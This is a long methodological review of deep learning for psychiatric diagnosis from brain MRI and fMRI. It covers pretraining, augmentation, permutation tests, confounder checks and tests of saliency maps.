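Transfer learning has produced better diagnostic results with structural MRI. Dufumier, Gori and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential of representation and transfer learning for anatomical neuroimaging*, tested deep networks on schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and autism. Networks trained from random starting weights performed about as well as standard machine learning. An ensemble of networks pretrained on about 10,000 scans of healthy people greatly outperformed the standard methods on two of the three diagnoses, both in held-out people and in external test sets. The clinical datasets had at most about 1,000 people. Part of the gain may come from the ensemble, since averaging several networks reduces variance even without pretraining.

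*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-JEPA, a model pretrained on far more data, with 1.55 million structural scans from 282,693 hospital patients. The baseline was an ordinary convolutional network, which detects local patterns in images, trained from scratch for each task. Across 41 combinations of task and scan type from 12 public datasets, Neuro-JEPA's AUC was on average 3.7% higher than the baseline's. None of the three other structural foundation models beat the baseline on average.

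The researchers also fine-tuned the models with only 16 to 256 positive cases. For multiple sclerosis and gliosis (a form of scarring in the brain), Neuro-JEPA's AUC was up to 15% higher than the best earlier foundation model's. These experiments compared only foundation models, so they don't show how much pretraining helps over the plain network when there are few patients.

Two differences could explain why pretraining worked better here than in fMRI. Neuro-JEPA learned from hospital patients, many of whom had visible abnormalities, while many fMRI models learned mostly from healthy volunteers. Many of its test tasks also involved strokes, tumours or dementia, which change anatomy much more than psychiatric conditions do. The public datasets did include autism and ADHD, but it is hard to judge performance on those two from an average over 41 combinations. Dufumier and colleagues provide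 more direct evidence for psychiatry.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training scans while keeping their labels. For example, a mirrored photograph of a cat is still labelled a cat. A network trained on these copies learns to ignore the alteration, which helps if the alteration is irrelevant to the label. Like extra time windows, the copies do not increase the number of patients.

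It is hard to know which changes to a brain scan are harmless. Lane and colleagues tested several such changes, called augmentations, while pretraining CortexMAE and measured how well it then identified the object a person was seeing. Without augmentation, accuracy was 30.4%. Varying the apparent time between volumes raised it to 31.7%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Changing the brightness lowered it to 29.7%, and mild cropping lowered it to 28.9%. Strong cropping, which also changed the proportions of the image, lowered it to 24.4%. Position on a flat map identifies the brain region, so a network that learns to ignore position loses useful information.

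In the study by Popov and colleagues, augmenting the data with shuffled scans improved the Transformer's classification of sex. However, shuffling would prevent a model from learning whether a scan runs forwards or backwards. If a disease affected only the timing of brain activity, shuffling would remove the signal. Augmentation can also cause leakage if researchers create the augmented copies before splitting the data.

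### Multi-task learning

Multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once, is another way to get more out of a small dataset. The tasks share the network's early layers but have separate outputs. For example, one output might distinguish people with schizophrenia from controls, and another people with autism from controls. Training minimises the sum of the tasks' errors. If the conditions affect the brain in similar ways, each one provides extra examples for the shared layers. If they don't, improving the shared layers for one task can make them worse for another.

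Harvey, Moreau and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in multi-task learning for fMRI-based diagnosis*, first tested multi-task learning where it should work, treating the prediction of age or sex at each site as a separate task. Sharing layers across tasks generally gave much better results than training a separate model for each site.

The benefit of the shared model depended on sample size. In UK Biobank, with more than 6,000 people, a shared model trained on three sites predicted sex better than a model trained on the same total number of people from one site. With fewer than 500 people, the shared model was worse at predicting age.

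Harvey and colleagues then applied the method to four psychiatric conditions, with 44 to 472 patients each, and seven rare genetic variants, with 19 to 103 carriers each. The variants are missing or duplicated stretches of DNA, and some of their effects on the brain resemble those of psychiatric conditions. Training on all eleven together lowered diagnostic accuracy, and the researchers found no pair that benefited from being trained together. They estimate that a successful multi-task model for psychiatric diagnosis from resting-state fMRI would probably need thousands of patients.

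## Negative controls and permutation tests

Most of the diagnostic scores in these benchmarks lie between 50% and 70%, which could result from luck, a site shortcut or a weak disease signal. Negative controls help distinguish these explanations by rerunning the analysis with the supposed source of the result removed. If the score stays the same, that source was not responsible for it.

### How a permutation test works

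A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one. It breaks the link between scans and diagnoses:

1. Run the whole pipeline with the real diagnoses and record the score.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that everyone keeps their own scan but may receive someone else's diagnosis.
3. Repeat the whole pipeline with the shuffled diagnoses and record the new score.
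4. Do steps 2 and 3 *m* times, and let *b* be the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real diagnoses.

The p-value is then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If diagnosis has nothing to do with the scans, the real arrangement is one more random arrangement, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores. That is why the formula adds 1 to both counts. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that many published genetics analyses use b/m instead, which can give an impossible p-value of zero. Using b/m also causes too many false alarms, with a rate of 9.5% for 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the corrected formula is exact if every shuffle gives a different arrangement and none repeats the real one. When repeats are possible, it is slightly too cautious.

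One run of Ubaida and colleagues' leak-free autism protocol took an hour. At that rate, retraining a deep network for each of 999 shuffles would take about six weeks. With 99 shuffles, the test would take four days, but p could not fall below 0.01.

Repeating only the last step of the pipeline in a permutation test saves time, but it can make pure noise look significant. In the earlier example, a researcher picked the ten best of 79,800 noise features using all 40 people and classified about 99% of them correctly. If the researcher shuffles the diagnoses after picking the features, the shuffled scores will be around 50% and p will be tiny. If the researcher shuffles them first, each rerun picks ten new features that fit the shuffled diagnoses and also scores about 99%. For this reason, *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* shuffled the diagnoses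 1,000 times before any analysis and repeated the selection of brain regions each time. A full rerun can expose this kind of leak, but it does not correct the inflated score.

Researchers must also shuffle the diagnoses between people, not between slices or time windows. If the training and test sets contain slices from the same people, a network can recognise each person and repeat their diagnosis from training, whether real or shuffled. Shuffling by person then produces scores as high as the real one, which reveals the leak. If researchers shuffle by slice instead, a person's slices no longer share a diagnosis, so the shuffled scores drop to about 50% and the leaky result looks significant.

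### The case of four test subjects

The size of the test set limits how small p can be. The Parkinson's study described earlier tested its networks on four people: two patients, A and B, and two people from the other group, C and D. Shuffling only these four diagnoses, with the network's predictions kept fixed, gives six possible pairs of patients: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD.

There are six arrangements, one of which is real. If the network classifies all four people correctly, none of the other five arrangements scores as high, so *b* is 0, *m* is 5 and

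p = (0 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 1/6 ≈ 0.17.

With fewer than three people per group, even a perfect score cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however many slices each person supplies. With three per group, there are 20 ways to assign the group labels to people, and a perfect score gives a p-value of exactly 0.05. With four per group, there are 70 ways, and a perfect score gives 0.014.

A test set of ten patients and ten controls has 184,756 possible arrangements of the diagnoses, which is enough for a permutation test to give a small p-value. But if the network labels half of the 20 people as patients, it must classify at least 16 correctly to get a p-value below 0.05. A classifier with a true accuracy of 61% would do that only about 6% of the time, so a non-significant result from such a small test is weak evidence that the scans contain no disease signal. With 40 people, it is better to cross-validate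 on all of them and shuffle everyone's diagnosis.

### Why a significant result can still be a shortcut

Shuffling diagnoses across all participants breaks their link with site, age and head motion as well as with the brain. A model that uses site, age or head motion can therefore score higher on the real diagnoses than on the shuffled ones.

Suppose hospital A supplies 40 patients and 10 controls, and hospital B supplies 10 patients and 40 controls. A network that detects only the hospital, and labels everyone from A a patient and everyone from B a control, is right for 80 of the 100 people. After an ordinary shuffle of the diagnoses, each hospital has about 25 people labelled as patients, so the same rule is right about half the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 1,000 shuffles, p will almost certainly be 0.001, the lowest value possible.

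Now suppose the researcher shuffles diagnoses only among people from the same hospital. Hospital A still has 40 patients and B still has 10, so the hospital rule is right for 80 people after every shuffle. Every shuffled score equals the real one, so p is 1. To get a low p-value, a network would have to tell patients from controls within a hospital.

In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, Chaibub Neto (2018) tested this restricted shuffle on simulated data with a binary confounder, such as sex.

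| Simulated data | Typical AUC after restricted shuffling | Real AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and confounder both affect the features and are strongly related to each other | about 0.9 | about 0.98 |
| Only the confounder affects the features, and it is related to the disease | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |
| Disease and confounder both affect the features but are unrelated to each other | 0.5 | above 0.8 |

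In the first row, the confounder could account for most of the performance, but the disease still added something, and p was below 0.0001. In the second row, p was 0.59. The average shuffled score therefore measures how much the model can gain from the confounder. For a covariance, Chaibub Neto proved that the split is exact:

Cov(X, Y) = average of Cov(X, Y*) + pCov(X, Y | C).

Here X is a feature, Y is the diagnosis, and Y* is the diagnosis after shuffling within each level of the confounder C. The last term is the partial covariance, the part of the relation between X and Y that C does not explain. Accuracy and AUC do not split as cleanly into separate terms.

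The restricted shuffle only deals with recorded confounders. It also needs groups, so researchers must divide a continuous variable such as age into bands, and wide bands can hide some of the confounding. Combining several variables soon leaves too few people in each group to shuffle. Four sites, two sexes and three age bands make 24 groups, which in a study of 40 people is an average of fewer than two per group. If all the controls come from one site and all the patients from another, shuffling within each site changes nothing and p is 1, so the test cannot detect a disease signal.

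### Predicting the diagnosis without the scan

A simpler check is to train a classifier on nuisance variables alone, such as age, sex, site and average head motion, using the same people and folds as the imaging model. If this baseline scores as high as the imaging model, the imaging score is no evidence that the scans add anything beyond these variables.

The best-known example comes from the ADHD-200 competition, in which teams had to sort people into controls and two subtypes of ADHD. In *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012) used a logistic regression on site, age, sex, handedness and IQ, but no scans. With 62.5% accuracy, they scored the most points of the 21 teams.

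They also compared the two kinds of data on the simpler task of separating ADHD from controls, using ten-fold cross-validation on 668 people. Calling everyone healthy was right 64.2% of the time. The best of their many fMRI models reached 70.7%, and the best model that used no scans reached 75.0%. On another 171 people, two models that used no scans scored 69.0% and 65.5%, compared with 55.0% for calling everyone healthy.

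IQ is a debatable choice of nuisance variable because it was lower on average in the ADHD groups and a clinic could measure it without a scanner. A baseline that includes IQ can fairly test whether an expensive scan is worthwhile, but it is poorly suited to testing whether the scan contains any sign of ADHD. Head motion raises the same problem in ADHD.

*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the scans and whose relation to the outcome differs between the sample and the population where the model will be used. Clinicians diagnose autism more often in males, so sex is a confound for an autism classifier only if the sample misrepresents that difference. Site is nearly always a confound, because a centre's share of patients in a research dataset mostly reflects how the researchers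 recruited.

A model can pass a permutation test and still score below a simple baseline. *Benchmarking Synolitic Graphs for Autism Classification from Multisite Resting-State fMRI* (Zaikin, Vlasenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that trains a small classifier for every pair of parcels and then combines the results. Its balanced accuracy in 871 people was 57.0%, and none of 1,000 shuffles scored as high (p = 0.001). But a logistic regression on age, sex and IQ reached 59.2%.

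The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the baseline covered only the 811 people with IQ data and left out the other 60. The baseline may also have inferred site from age and sex, which differed between centres. Still, the permutation test would have been just as significant even if the 57.0% had come entirely from such differences.

Zaikin and colleagues also subtracted the average effects of age, sex and head motion from the scans, which they estimated from each training fold. The score of the 57.0% model fell to 55.6%. Logistic regression on the connectivity matrix scored 67.9% before the correction, 66.9% after it, and about 66% at unseen sites. Age, sex, motion and a simple site shortcut are therefore unlikely to explain most of its accuracy.

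A model that beats the nuisance-variable baseline may still use those variables alongside a disease signal. The baseline must also be flexible enough to capture interactions between them. If age predicts diagnosis at one site but not another, a logistic regression without interaction terms may miss this pattern while a deep network learns it from the scans.

*Confound-leakage* shows that correcting scans for a confound can put information about the diagnosis into the corrected features. The recommended check is to shuffle the features between people, which destroys any real signal, and then apply the correction. If a model can still predict the diagnosis, the correction is supplying the information. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, advise against correcting for every available variable and use restricted shuffling to measure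 the bias that remains after each choice of variables.

### The partial confounder test

The nuisance-only baseline measures how well a different model predicts from the nuisance variables alone. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduced the partial confounder test, which examines the imaging model's own predictions and does not require retraining.

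A correlation between predictions and site is not enough to show bias. If one hospital has more patients, a perfect classifier will give higher scores there. The null hypothesis is therefore that among people with the same diagnosis, the predictions are unrelated to the confounder. In symbols, it is

ŷ ⊥ c | y,

where ŷ is the prediction, c is the confounder, y is the diagnosis and ⊥ means "is independent of". In the two-hospital example, the rule that calls everyone from A a patient violates this condition. Among the 50 real patients, it labels the 40 at A patients and the 10 at B controls.

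The test needs only the diagnosis, the prediction and the confounder for each person:

1. Measure how strongly the predictions are related to the confounder.
2. Estimate how the confounder depends on the diagnosis.
3. Shuffle the confounder between people in a way that preserves this dependence. For site and a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is close to shuffling site labels separately among patients and among controls.
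4. Measure the relation again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which it is at least as strong as in the real data.

The test makes no assumption about the distribution of the predictions, which is useful because the outputs of neural networks often have odd distributions. But it assumes that step 2 describes the confounder well. For a continuous confounder such as head motion, Spisak's version assumes a smooth relation with normally distributed scatter. In simulations, moderate departures from these assumptions did little harm, but extreme ones caused too many false positives.

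A small p-value here means that the predictions depend on the confounder. A companion method, the full confounder test, starts from the hypothesis that the confounder explains everything the predictions share with the diagnosis. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* explains that a small p-value in that test is favorable, because it means that the confounder does not fully drive the model.

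A large p-value in the partial test is reassuring only if the sample is large. The table shows how often the test detected a real bias in Spisak's simulations.

| People | Share of variation in predictions due to the confounder | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 94–100% |
| 500 | 4% | 84–100% |
| 100 | 12% | 75–98% |
| 50 | 12% | at least 50% |

With 50 people, the test can miss a substantial bias about half the time.

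Spisak applied the test to an autism classifier trained on resting-state connectivity from 866 people in ABIDE. Without correction, the AUC was 0.71 and the predictions depended on both imaging centre and head motion (p < 0.0001 for each). ComBat, the harmonisation method described earlier, raised the AUC to 0.75 but left some dependence on centre (p = 0.009). Regressing centre out of each connection also gave an AUC of 0.75, and the test then detected no remaining bias.

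The AUC rose when Spisak reduced the influence of centre, so that influence had been lowering it. A significant partial confounder test therefore does not mean that a model's measured performance is inflated. Predictions can also differ between centres for a good reason. If one hospital treats more severely ill patients and the model responds to severity, that hospital's patients will get higher predicted scores than patients elsewhere.

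### Probing untrained networks and raw images

Foundation models need further controls, because a successful probe has at least three possible explanations. The network may have learned the information the probe detects during pretraining, its architecture may preserve that information even with random weights, or the information may be obvious in the scan. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, distinguished these explanations by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input.

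Most of the study used structural MRI from ABIDE, with 546 people at six sites in the first release and a matched set of six other sites from the second. Rahbar compared three copies of the SwinUNETR network: one pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, one pretrained on CT scans, and one with random weights. For the raw-image control, he shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and gave the 1,728 values directly to the probe.

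To compare tasks with different numbers of categories, Rahbar rescaled balanced accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

d = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where K is the number of categories and negative values count as 0. With six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of about 96%. The table gives the scores for predicting site, using the deepest layer of each network.

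| Input to the probe | First ABIDE release | Second ABIDE release |
|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on brain scans | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Network pretrained on CT scans | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Shrunken raw image | 0.95 | not reported |

Pretraining was not needed to identify the site. Over 200 matched splits of the first release, the untrained network was equivalent to both pretrained ones within a margin of 0.05. Two other untrained architectures also scored above 0.9 on average. The shrunken image was a much poorer source of information about sex, with a score of 0.33, and age, with an *R*² of 0.07 (the probe explained 7% of the variation in age).

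Rahbar then removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' outputs. Site remained almost as easy to predict, so recruitment differences in these three variables were not the main cause. He had deliberately done little preprocessing, without removing the skull or aligning the heads to a template. Head position and the edges of the image may therefore have helped identify the site, and the scores could be lower for fully processed scans.

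Rahbar also tested whether pretraining helped predict age, sex or autism, comparing two pretrained networks with the untrained network at five depths for each target, for a total of 30 comparisons. On a single split of the data, the pretrained network scored at least 0.05 higher in five of them. The largest difference was for autism, with a score of 0.241 against 0.084, or a balanced accuracy of 62% against 54%. A paper that reported only this split could have presented that difference as evidence that pretraining had captured something about autism.

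Averaged over 50 splits, that lead shrank to 0.023. Only one of the 30 comparisons still favoured pretraining by at least 0.05, while nine favoured the untrained network by at least that much. In the one that favoured pretraining, the network pretrained on CT scans scored 0.153 for autism and the untrained one scored 0.094. Their results overlapped heavily, with the middle 90% running from 0.06 to 0.25 for the pretrained network and from 0.00 to 0.20 for the untrained one.

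Pretraining could still be useful for diagnosis. All the networks predicted autism weakly, and Rahbar acknowledges that the comparison might miss a real advantage. He tested only two pretrained networks, both with the same architecture, and did not test diagnosis at unseen sites.

Site information can also be hard to separate from useful information. When Rahbar removed the directions that identified site at all five depths of the network, the overlap between its outlines of brain structures and the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Removing the same number of random directions barely changed the overlap.

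The fMRI part of the study was smaller, passing connectivity matrices from 534 people at six ABIDE sites through five random layers. As with the structural scans, performance was measured by rescaled accuracy for site, autism and sex, and by *R*² for age.

| Input to the probe | Site | Autism | Sex | Age (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity matrix | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| After one random layer | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
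| After five random layers | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Site was again the easiest attribute to predict. Part of the site information remained after five random layers, while age information disappeared almost at once. But the random layers lost much of the site information in fMRI, whereas the deeper layers of the untrained network made site easier to predict in structural MRI. Results from one kind of network or scan may therefore not apply to another.

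Rahbar tested no pretrained fMRI model, so his results cannot show whether pretraining adds site information in fMRI. Tao and colleagues found that site was easier to predict from BrainLM's embeddings than from connectivity matrices, but pretraining may not be the reason. BrainLM takes in time series, and calculating correlations discards some of the information in them, such as differences in signal strength. A fair test would compare BrainLM's embeddings with those from an untrained BrainLM and with the time series themselves. Rahbar notes that the original BrainLM and Brain-JEPA papers did not test untrained copies of their models. In his own study, the two controls took only a few hours of computing.

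### What each check can exclude

The table also includes the test that shuffles the order of time points, described with the benchmarks.

| Check | False explanation it can exclude | Explanations it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle diagnoses between everyone and repeat the whole pipeline | The score is due to chance, or to feature selection that used the test labels | Site, age, motion and other shortcuts |
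| Shuffle diagnoses only within each site | The score comes only from different shares of patients at each site | Differences between patients and controls within a site, such as motion or medication |
| Nuisance-only baseline | Recorded nuisance variables alone predict the diagnosis just as well | Unrecorded variables, or a model that uses nuisance variables as well as the disease |
| Partial confounder test, in a large sample | The predictions depend strongly on a recorded confounder | Unrecorded confounders, and weak dependence that the test missed |
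| Same probe on an untrained network | Pretraining produced the result, when the architecture alone is enough | A shortcut already present in the scans |
| Same probe on the raw input | The network was needed to extract the information | A shortcut that is hard to read from the raw input but easy to read from the network's output |
| Retrain on scans with shuffled time points | High accuracy requires the order of brain activity | A shortcut that does not depend on time order |

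## Tests of the maps that explain a model's decisions

Negative controls can show that a score is not due to chance or to a recorded variable such as site, but they don't show which parts of a scan a network relied on. Researchers use saliency maps to identify those parts, and often present the highlighted regions as signs of the disease. This interpretation may be wrong because the map is a poor guide to what the network used, or because the network used something other than the disease. A better mapping method can fix only the first problem.

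### How saliency maps are computed

Many methods start from the gradient. If F(x) is the score a network gives scan x for "patient", the gradient with respect to one input x_j is the rate at which the score changes when x_j alone changes slightly. Gradients are noisy, and they are zero wherever the score has levelled off. Suppose the score rises with the strength of one brain connection until the strength reaches 1, then stays flat. At a strength of 3 the gradient is zero, even though the connection has raised the score.

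Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline scan x′, often all zeros, to the real scan:

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂x_j da.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so the result is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the full rise in the score. The values for all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method divides the change in score among the inputs, in a way that depends on the baseline.

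SmoothGrad needs no baseline. It adds random noise to the scan N times and averages the gradients:

SG_j(x) = (1/N) Σ_{k=1}^{N} ∂F(x + ε_k)/∂x_j,

where each ε_k is a fresh set of normally distributed noise values. Averaging removes much of the fine-grained noise in the gradients. Researchers can also average integrated gradients over noisy copies in the same way.

GradCAM uses a late layer of a convolutional network, usually the last convolutional layer. Each channel of that layer is a coarse map of where the network detected some pattern. GradCAM weights each channel by how strongly the score responds to it, sums the channels, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the scan.

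Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed into it. The rules for splitting differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed +9 and −3, the basic rule assigns them 9 and −3. A rule that counts only positive contributions assigns them 6 and 0.

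### Training on 15 people per class

In *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics* (2022), Mahfuzur Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues tried to obtain trustworthy maps from small fMRI samples. They used a pretrained network called whole MILC and tested its maps with a second classifier.

Whole MILC takes the time series of 53 brain networks, cut into overlapping windows of 20 volumes. One LSTM turns each window into an embedding, and a second LSTM combines these into one embedding for the whole scan. Both use attention, which gives some time points more weight than others. The researchers added attention because in an ordinary LSTM the gradients for early time points tend to fade, which leaves the map almost blank there.

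In pretraining, the network learns to match each window to the scan it came from. For window *t* of person *i*, with embedding z_t^i, and whole-scan embeddings c^k for N people, training maximises

log [ exp f(z_t^i, c^i) / Σ_k exp f(z_t^i, c^k) ],

where f measures how well a window and a scan match. The researchers pretrained on 700 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, and the network reached 89% accuracy on another 123. This task rewards anything that distinguishes one scan from another, which could be stable brain organisation but also a habit of moving or that day's noise.

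They then trained it to recognise autism (569 people from ABIDE), schizophrenia (311 from FBIRN) and Alzheimer's disease (372 from OASIS, a study of ageing). They used five or six folds, with ten random seeds per fold, and varied the number of training participants, with as few as 15 per class. With so few people, the pretrained network had a higher AUC than the same network without pretraining for all three conditions. The gap mostly closed as the training set grew.

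The original version of the method gave a less consistent result for autism. In *Whole MILC*, Mahmood, Rahman and colleagues (2020) used a convolutional network for the windows. With 15 training participants from the schizophrenia dataset COBRE, pretraining raised the median AUC by about 0.20. With only 32 test participants, each AUC had a standard error of roughly 0.09, but a gap of 0.20 on the same people is probably real. Pretraining did not work well with 15 training participants from ABIDE. The researchers suspected that age was the cause, since participants averaged 29 years old in the pretraining data and 17 in ABIDE.

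### The Retain and Retrain test

Deleting the highlighted data and watching the network's accuracy fall is the obvious test of a map, but a scan with pieces missing looks unlike anything the network saw in training, so accuracy could fall for that reason alone. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by training a new classifier on the altered scans. Their test, Retain and Retrain, has five steps:

1. Train whole MILC and compute a map for every person, including those in the test fold, using integrated gradients with or without added noise.
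2. Keep the 5% of values in each person's time series with the highest scores, and set the rest to zero.
3. Calculate a connectivity matrix from what remains.
4. Train a non-linear SVM on these matrices and test it, with the same folds as before.
5. Repeat with a random 5% of values and compare.

The SVM's AUC was clearly higher with the salient 5% than with the random 5% for all three conditions, even when whole MILC had trained on only 15 people per class. With limited training data, maps from pretrained networks usually performed better than those from networks without pretraining. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the maps identify parts of the signal relevant to each disorder.

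The result shows that the maps are not random. But the test measures only whether the retained data predict the label, and they could do so because of a site effect. In the earlier two-hospital example, a network that recognised only the hospital was 80% accurate. Its maps would highlight whatever distinguished the two scanners. An SVM trained on the highlighted data could approach 80% too, while one trained on random data would do worse. This is a real possibility for ABIDE. It is less likely for FBIRN, where site is nearly unrelated to diagnosis, but head motion or medication could have the same effect there.

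The maps can also pass the first network's prediction to the SVM, because each map explains the score of the class that the network predicted. People it labels patients get a "patient" map, and everyone else gets a "control" map. For example, the network's patient score might depend on brain networks A and B, and its control score on C and D. In people it labels patients, only A and B would keep any signal, so the correlation between C and D would be missing. In people it labels controls, the correlation between A and B would be missing instead. The SVM could recover the predicted label just by checking which correlation is missing.

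This leak can't raise the SVM's accuracy above chance if the first network performs at chance on the test people, because the SVM would only reproduce that network's predictions. But the leak does mean that passing the test may only confirm that the first network was accurate, which cross-validation had already established.

The same study also found that, in schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, the top 5% of map values clustered in short bursts for patients but were spread evenly over the scan for controls. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the disease shows up at particular moments. It also makes the leak more plausible, because an SVM could tell the groups apart by the pattern of zeros in their maps. In autism, the timing was similar in both groups, although the maps could still differ in which brain networks they retained.

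The random baseline was also weak. After Rahman and colleagues discard the first five volumes, an FBIRN scan has 157 time points for each of 53 brain networks. Keeping a random 5% of these values leaves each network with about eight. Two networks then share 157 × 0.05² ≈ 0.4 time points on average, and about two-thirds of pairs share none, so most of the correlations are meaningless. If the same number of values fell within eight time points, every pair would share all eight. Clustered values would therefore give better estimates of connectivity even if the clusters had nothing to do with disease. Rahman and colleagues attribute the random baseline's improvement at higher percentages to better-estimated connectivity.

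Integrated gradients may also favour large signals, because it multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. The correlation between two signals depends most on the time points where both are far from their averages. Keeping the largest values would therefore preserve much of a person's ordinary connectivity matrix, even if no network had chosen them.

A few extra controls would separate these explanations:

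| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Repeat the test at hospitals absent from training | The maps highlight site differences |
| Explain the patient score for everybody, whatever the prediction | The choice of map reveals the prediction |
| Keep each map's pattern of zeros but replace the retained values with noise | The shape of the map reveals the prediction |
| Shift each map in time by a random amount | Clustering alone improves the correlations |
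| Keep the 5% of values furthest from average | Large signals are enough, without a network |

### Structural scans with a known answer

In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) created tasks in which they knew which brain areas held the relevant information, then checked whether the maps highlighted those areas. They used about 45,000 structural scans from UK Biobank.

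A network asked to predict the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, could do so from head size, for example, because people with large brains tend to have large caudates. A map that highlighted other regions might then be correct, so the task would not work as a test without adjustment. Siegel and colleagues therefore removed what the target measure shared with the rest of the brain. They summarised measurements of other regions as principal components, predicted the target from these by linear regression, and kept the part the regression could not explain. The network then had to predict this remainder from the unaltered scan.

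To check that the information was local, the researchers blanked out the target region and everything within 2 cm of it, then retrained the network. For the brightness of the pallidum, another deep structure, the network's predictions explained 74% of the variation when it had the whole scan and none when the region was missing. The other targets gave similar results, with small exceptions for the brain stem and the fluid-filled ventricles.

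The researchers made the tasks progressively more realistic. In two "artificial diseases", a person counted as a patient if one corrected measure was high and another was low, for instance a large gyrus rectus (a strip of cortex above the eyes) and a small caudate. The network classified 83% and 80% of people correctly in these tasks, compared with 75% for calling everyone healthy. In another task, the network predicted the total volume of white-matter lesions, whose location varies from person to person. In the last, it predicted age. No exact answer exists for which regions the age maps should highlight, so the researchers compared them with regions known to change with age.

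The main measure was relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total importance that lies in the correct place:

RMA = importance inside the target region / importance in the whole map.

They also counted a hit when the target was among the three highest-scoring of about 100 brain regions, which would happen 3% of the time with a random ranking. They counted high importance more than 2 cm from the target as a false positive. The table compares SmoothGrad with GradCAM on hits, and with one common version of relevance propagation on false positives.

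| Target | Hits: GradCAM | Hits: SmoothGrad | False positives: relevance propagation | False positives: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 40% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 86% | 22% |
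| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 15% | 2% |

Using an earlier layer improved GradCAM for some targets and made it worse for others. Three other versions of relevance propagation also produced many false positives. SmoothGrad had the best relevance mass accuracy for the lesions as well. The ranking of methods was much the same with a different network architecture.

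These failures matter because GradCAM and relevance propagation are the most widely used methods in brain imaging. Siegel and colleagues cite a review that found 23 uses of GradCAM and five of relevance propagation.

Siegel and colleagues think that GradCAM and relevance propagation suit photographs better than brain scans. GradCAM relies on the late layers of a network representing large, distinct objects, but a thin strip of cortex is neither large nor distinct. The popular rules for relevance propagation are tuned to give clean outlines in photographs, which may shift importance towards sharp boundaries such as the edges of the ventricles. When the researchers ran the same methods on photographs with outlined objects, GradCAM and relevance propagation did well and SmoothGrad did worse. The basic rule for relevance propagation, which amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient, did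 well on brain scans, so the fault lies in the popular rules rather than in the whole approach.

The false-positive figures may include regions that the network did use. The correction subtracts brain-wide influences from the target, so a network may need to use the rest of the brain to estimate what to subtract. Blanking out the target shows that it is necessary, but not that the network uses nothing else. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a useful map should highlight the target anyway. GradCAM's misses are hard to explain this way, since the network could not have made its predictions without the target.

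### From 36,000 structural scans to 40 fMRI scans

SmoothGrad's success is good evidence that a map can be accurate when a network has learned a strong, localised signal. This success did not require very accurate predictions, since the least predictable target had an R² of only 0.27. But for most of these tasks, the networks were trained on about 36,600 people, roughly 900 times as many as in a study of 40.

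A network trained on scans from 40 people is likely to rely partly on chance patterns. A faithful map would highlight those patterns, so a map from a network trained on 40 other people would look different. The benchmark cannot show how often this happens, because its networks had enough data to learn the right region.

Siegel and colleagues also say they did not test fMRI or transformers. An end-to-end fMRI model takes in signals that vary over time, and a disease may alter the relation between two regions while each region's own signal remains normal. It isn't obvious what a correct map of such an effect would look like. Their tasks also deliberately excluded site effects and other shortcuts, so that any error would come from the mapping method. In a clinical dataset, a method that passed their test could still produce a faithful map of a shortcut the model relies on.

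### Why an uninformative feature can look important

Even without shortcuts or sampling error, a faithful map can highlight features that have nothing to do with the disease. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, explain this with two features:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

Suppose two features are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the disease signal and d is noise that affects both features, such as the effect of breathing on two connections. The best classifier calculates x₁ − x₂ = s, which removes the noise. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important, although x₂ contains no information about the disease. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

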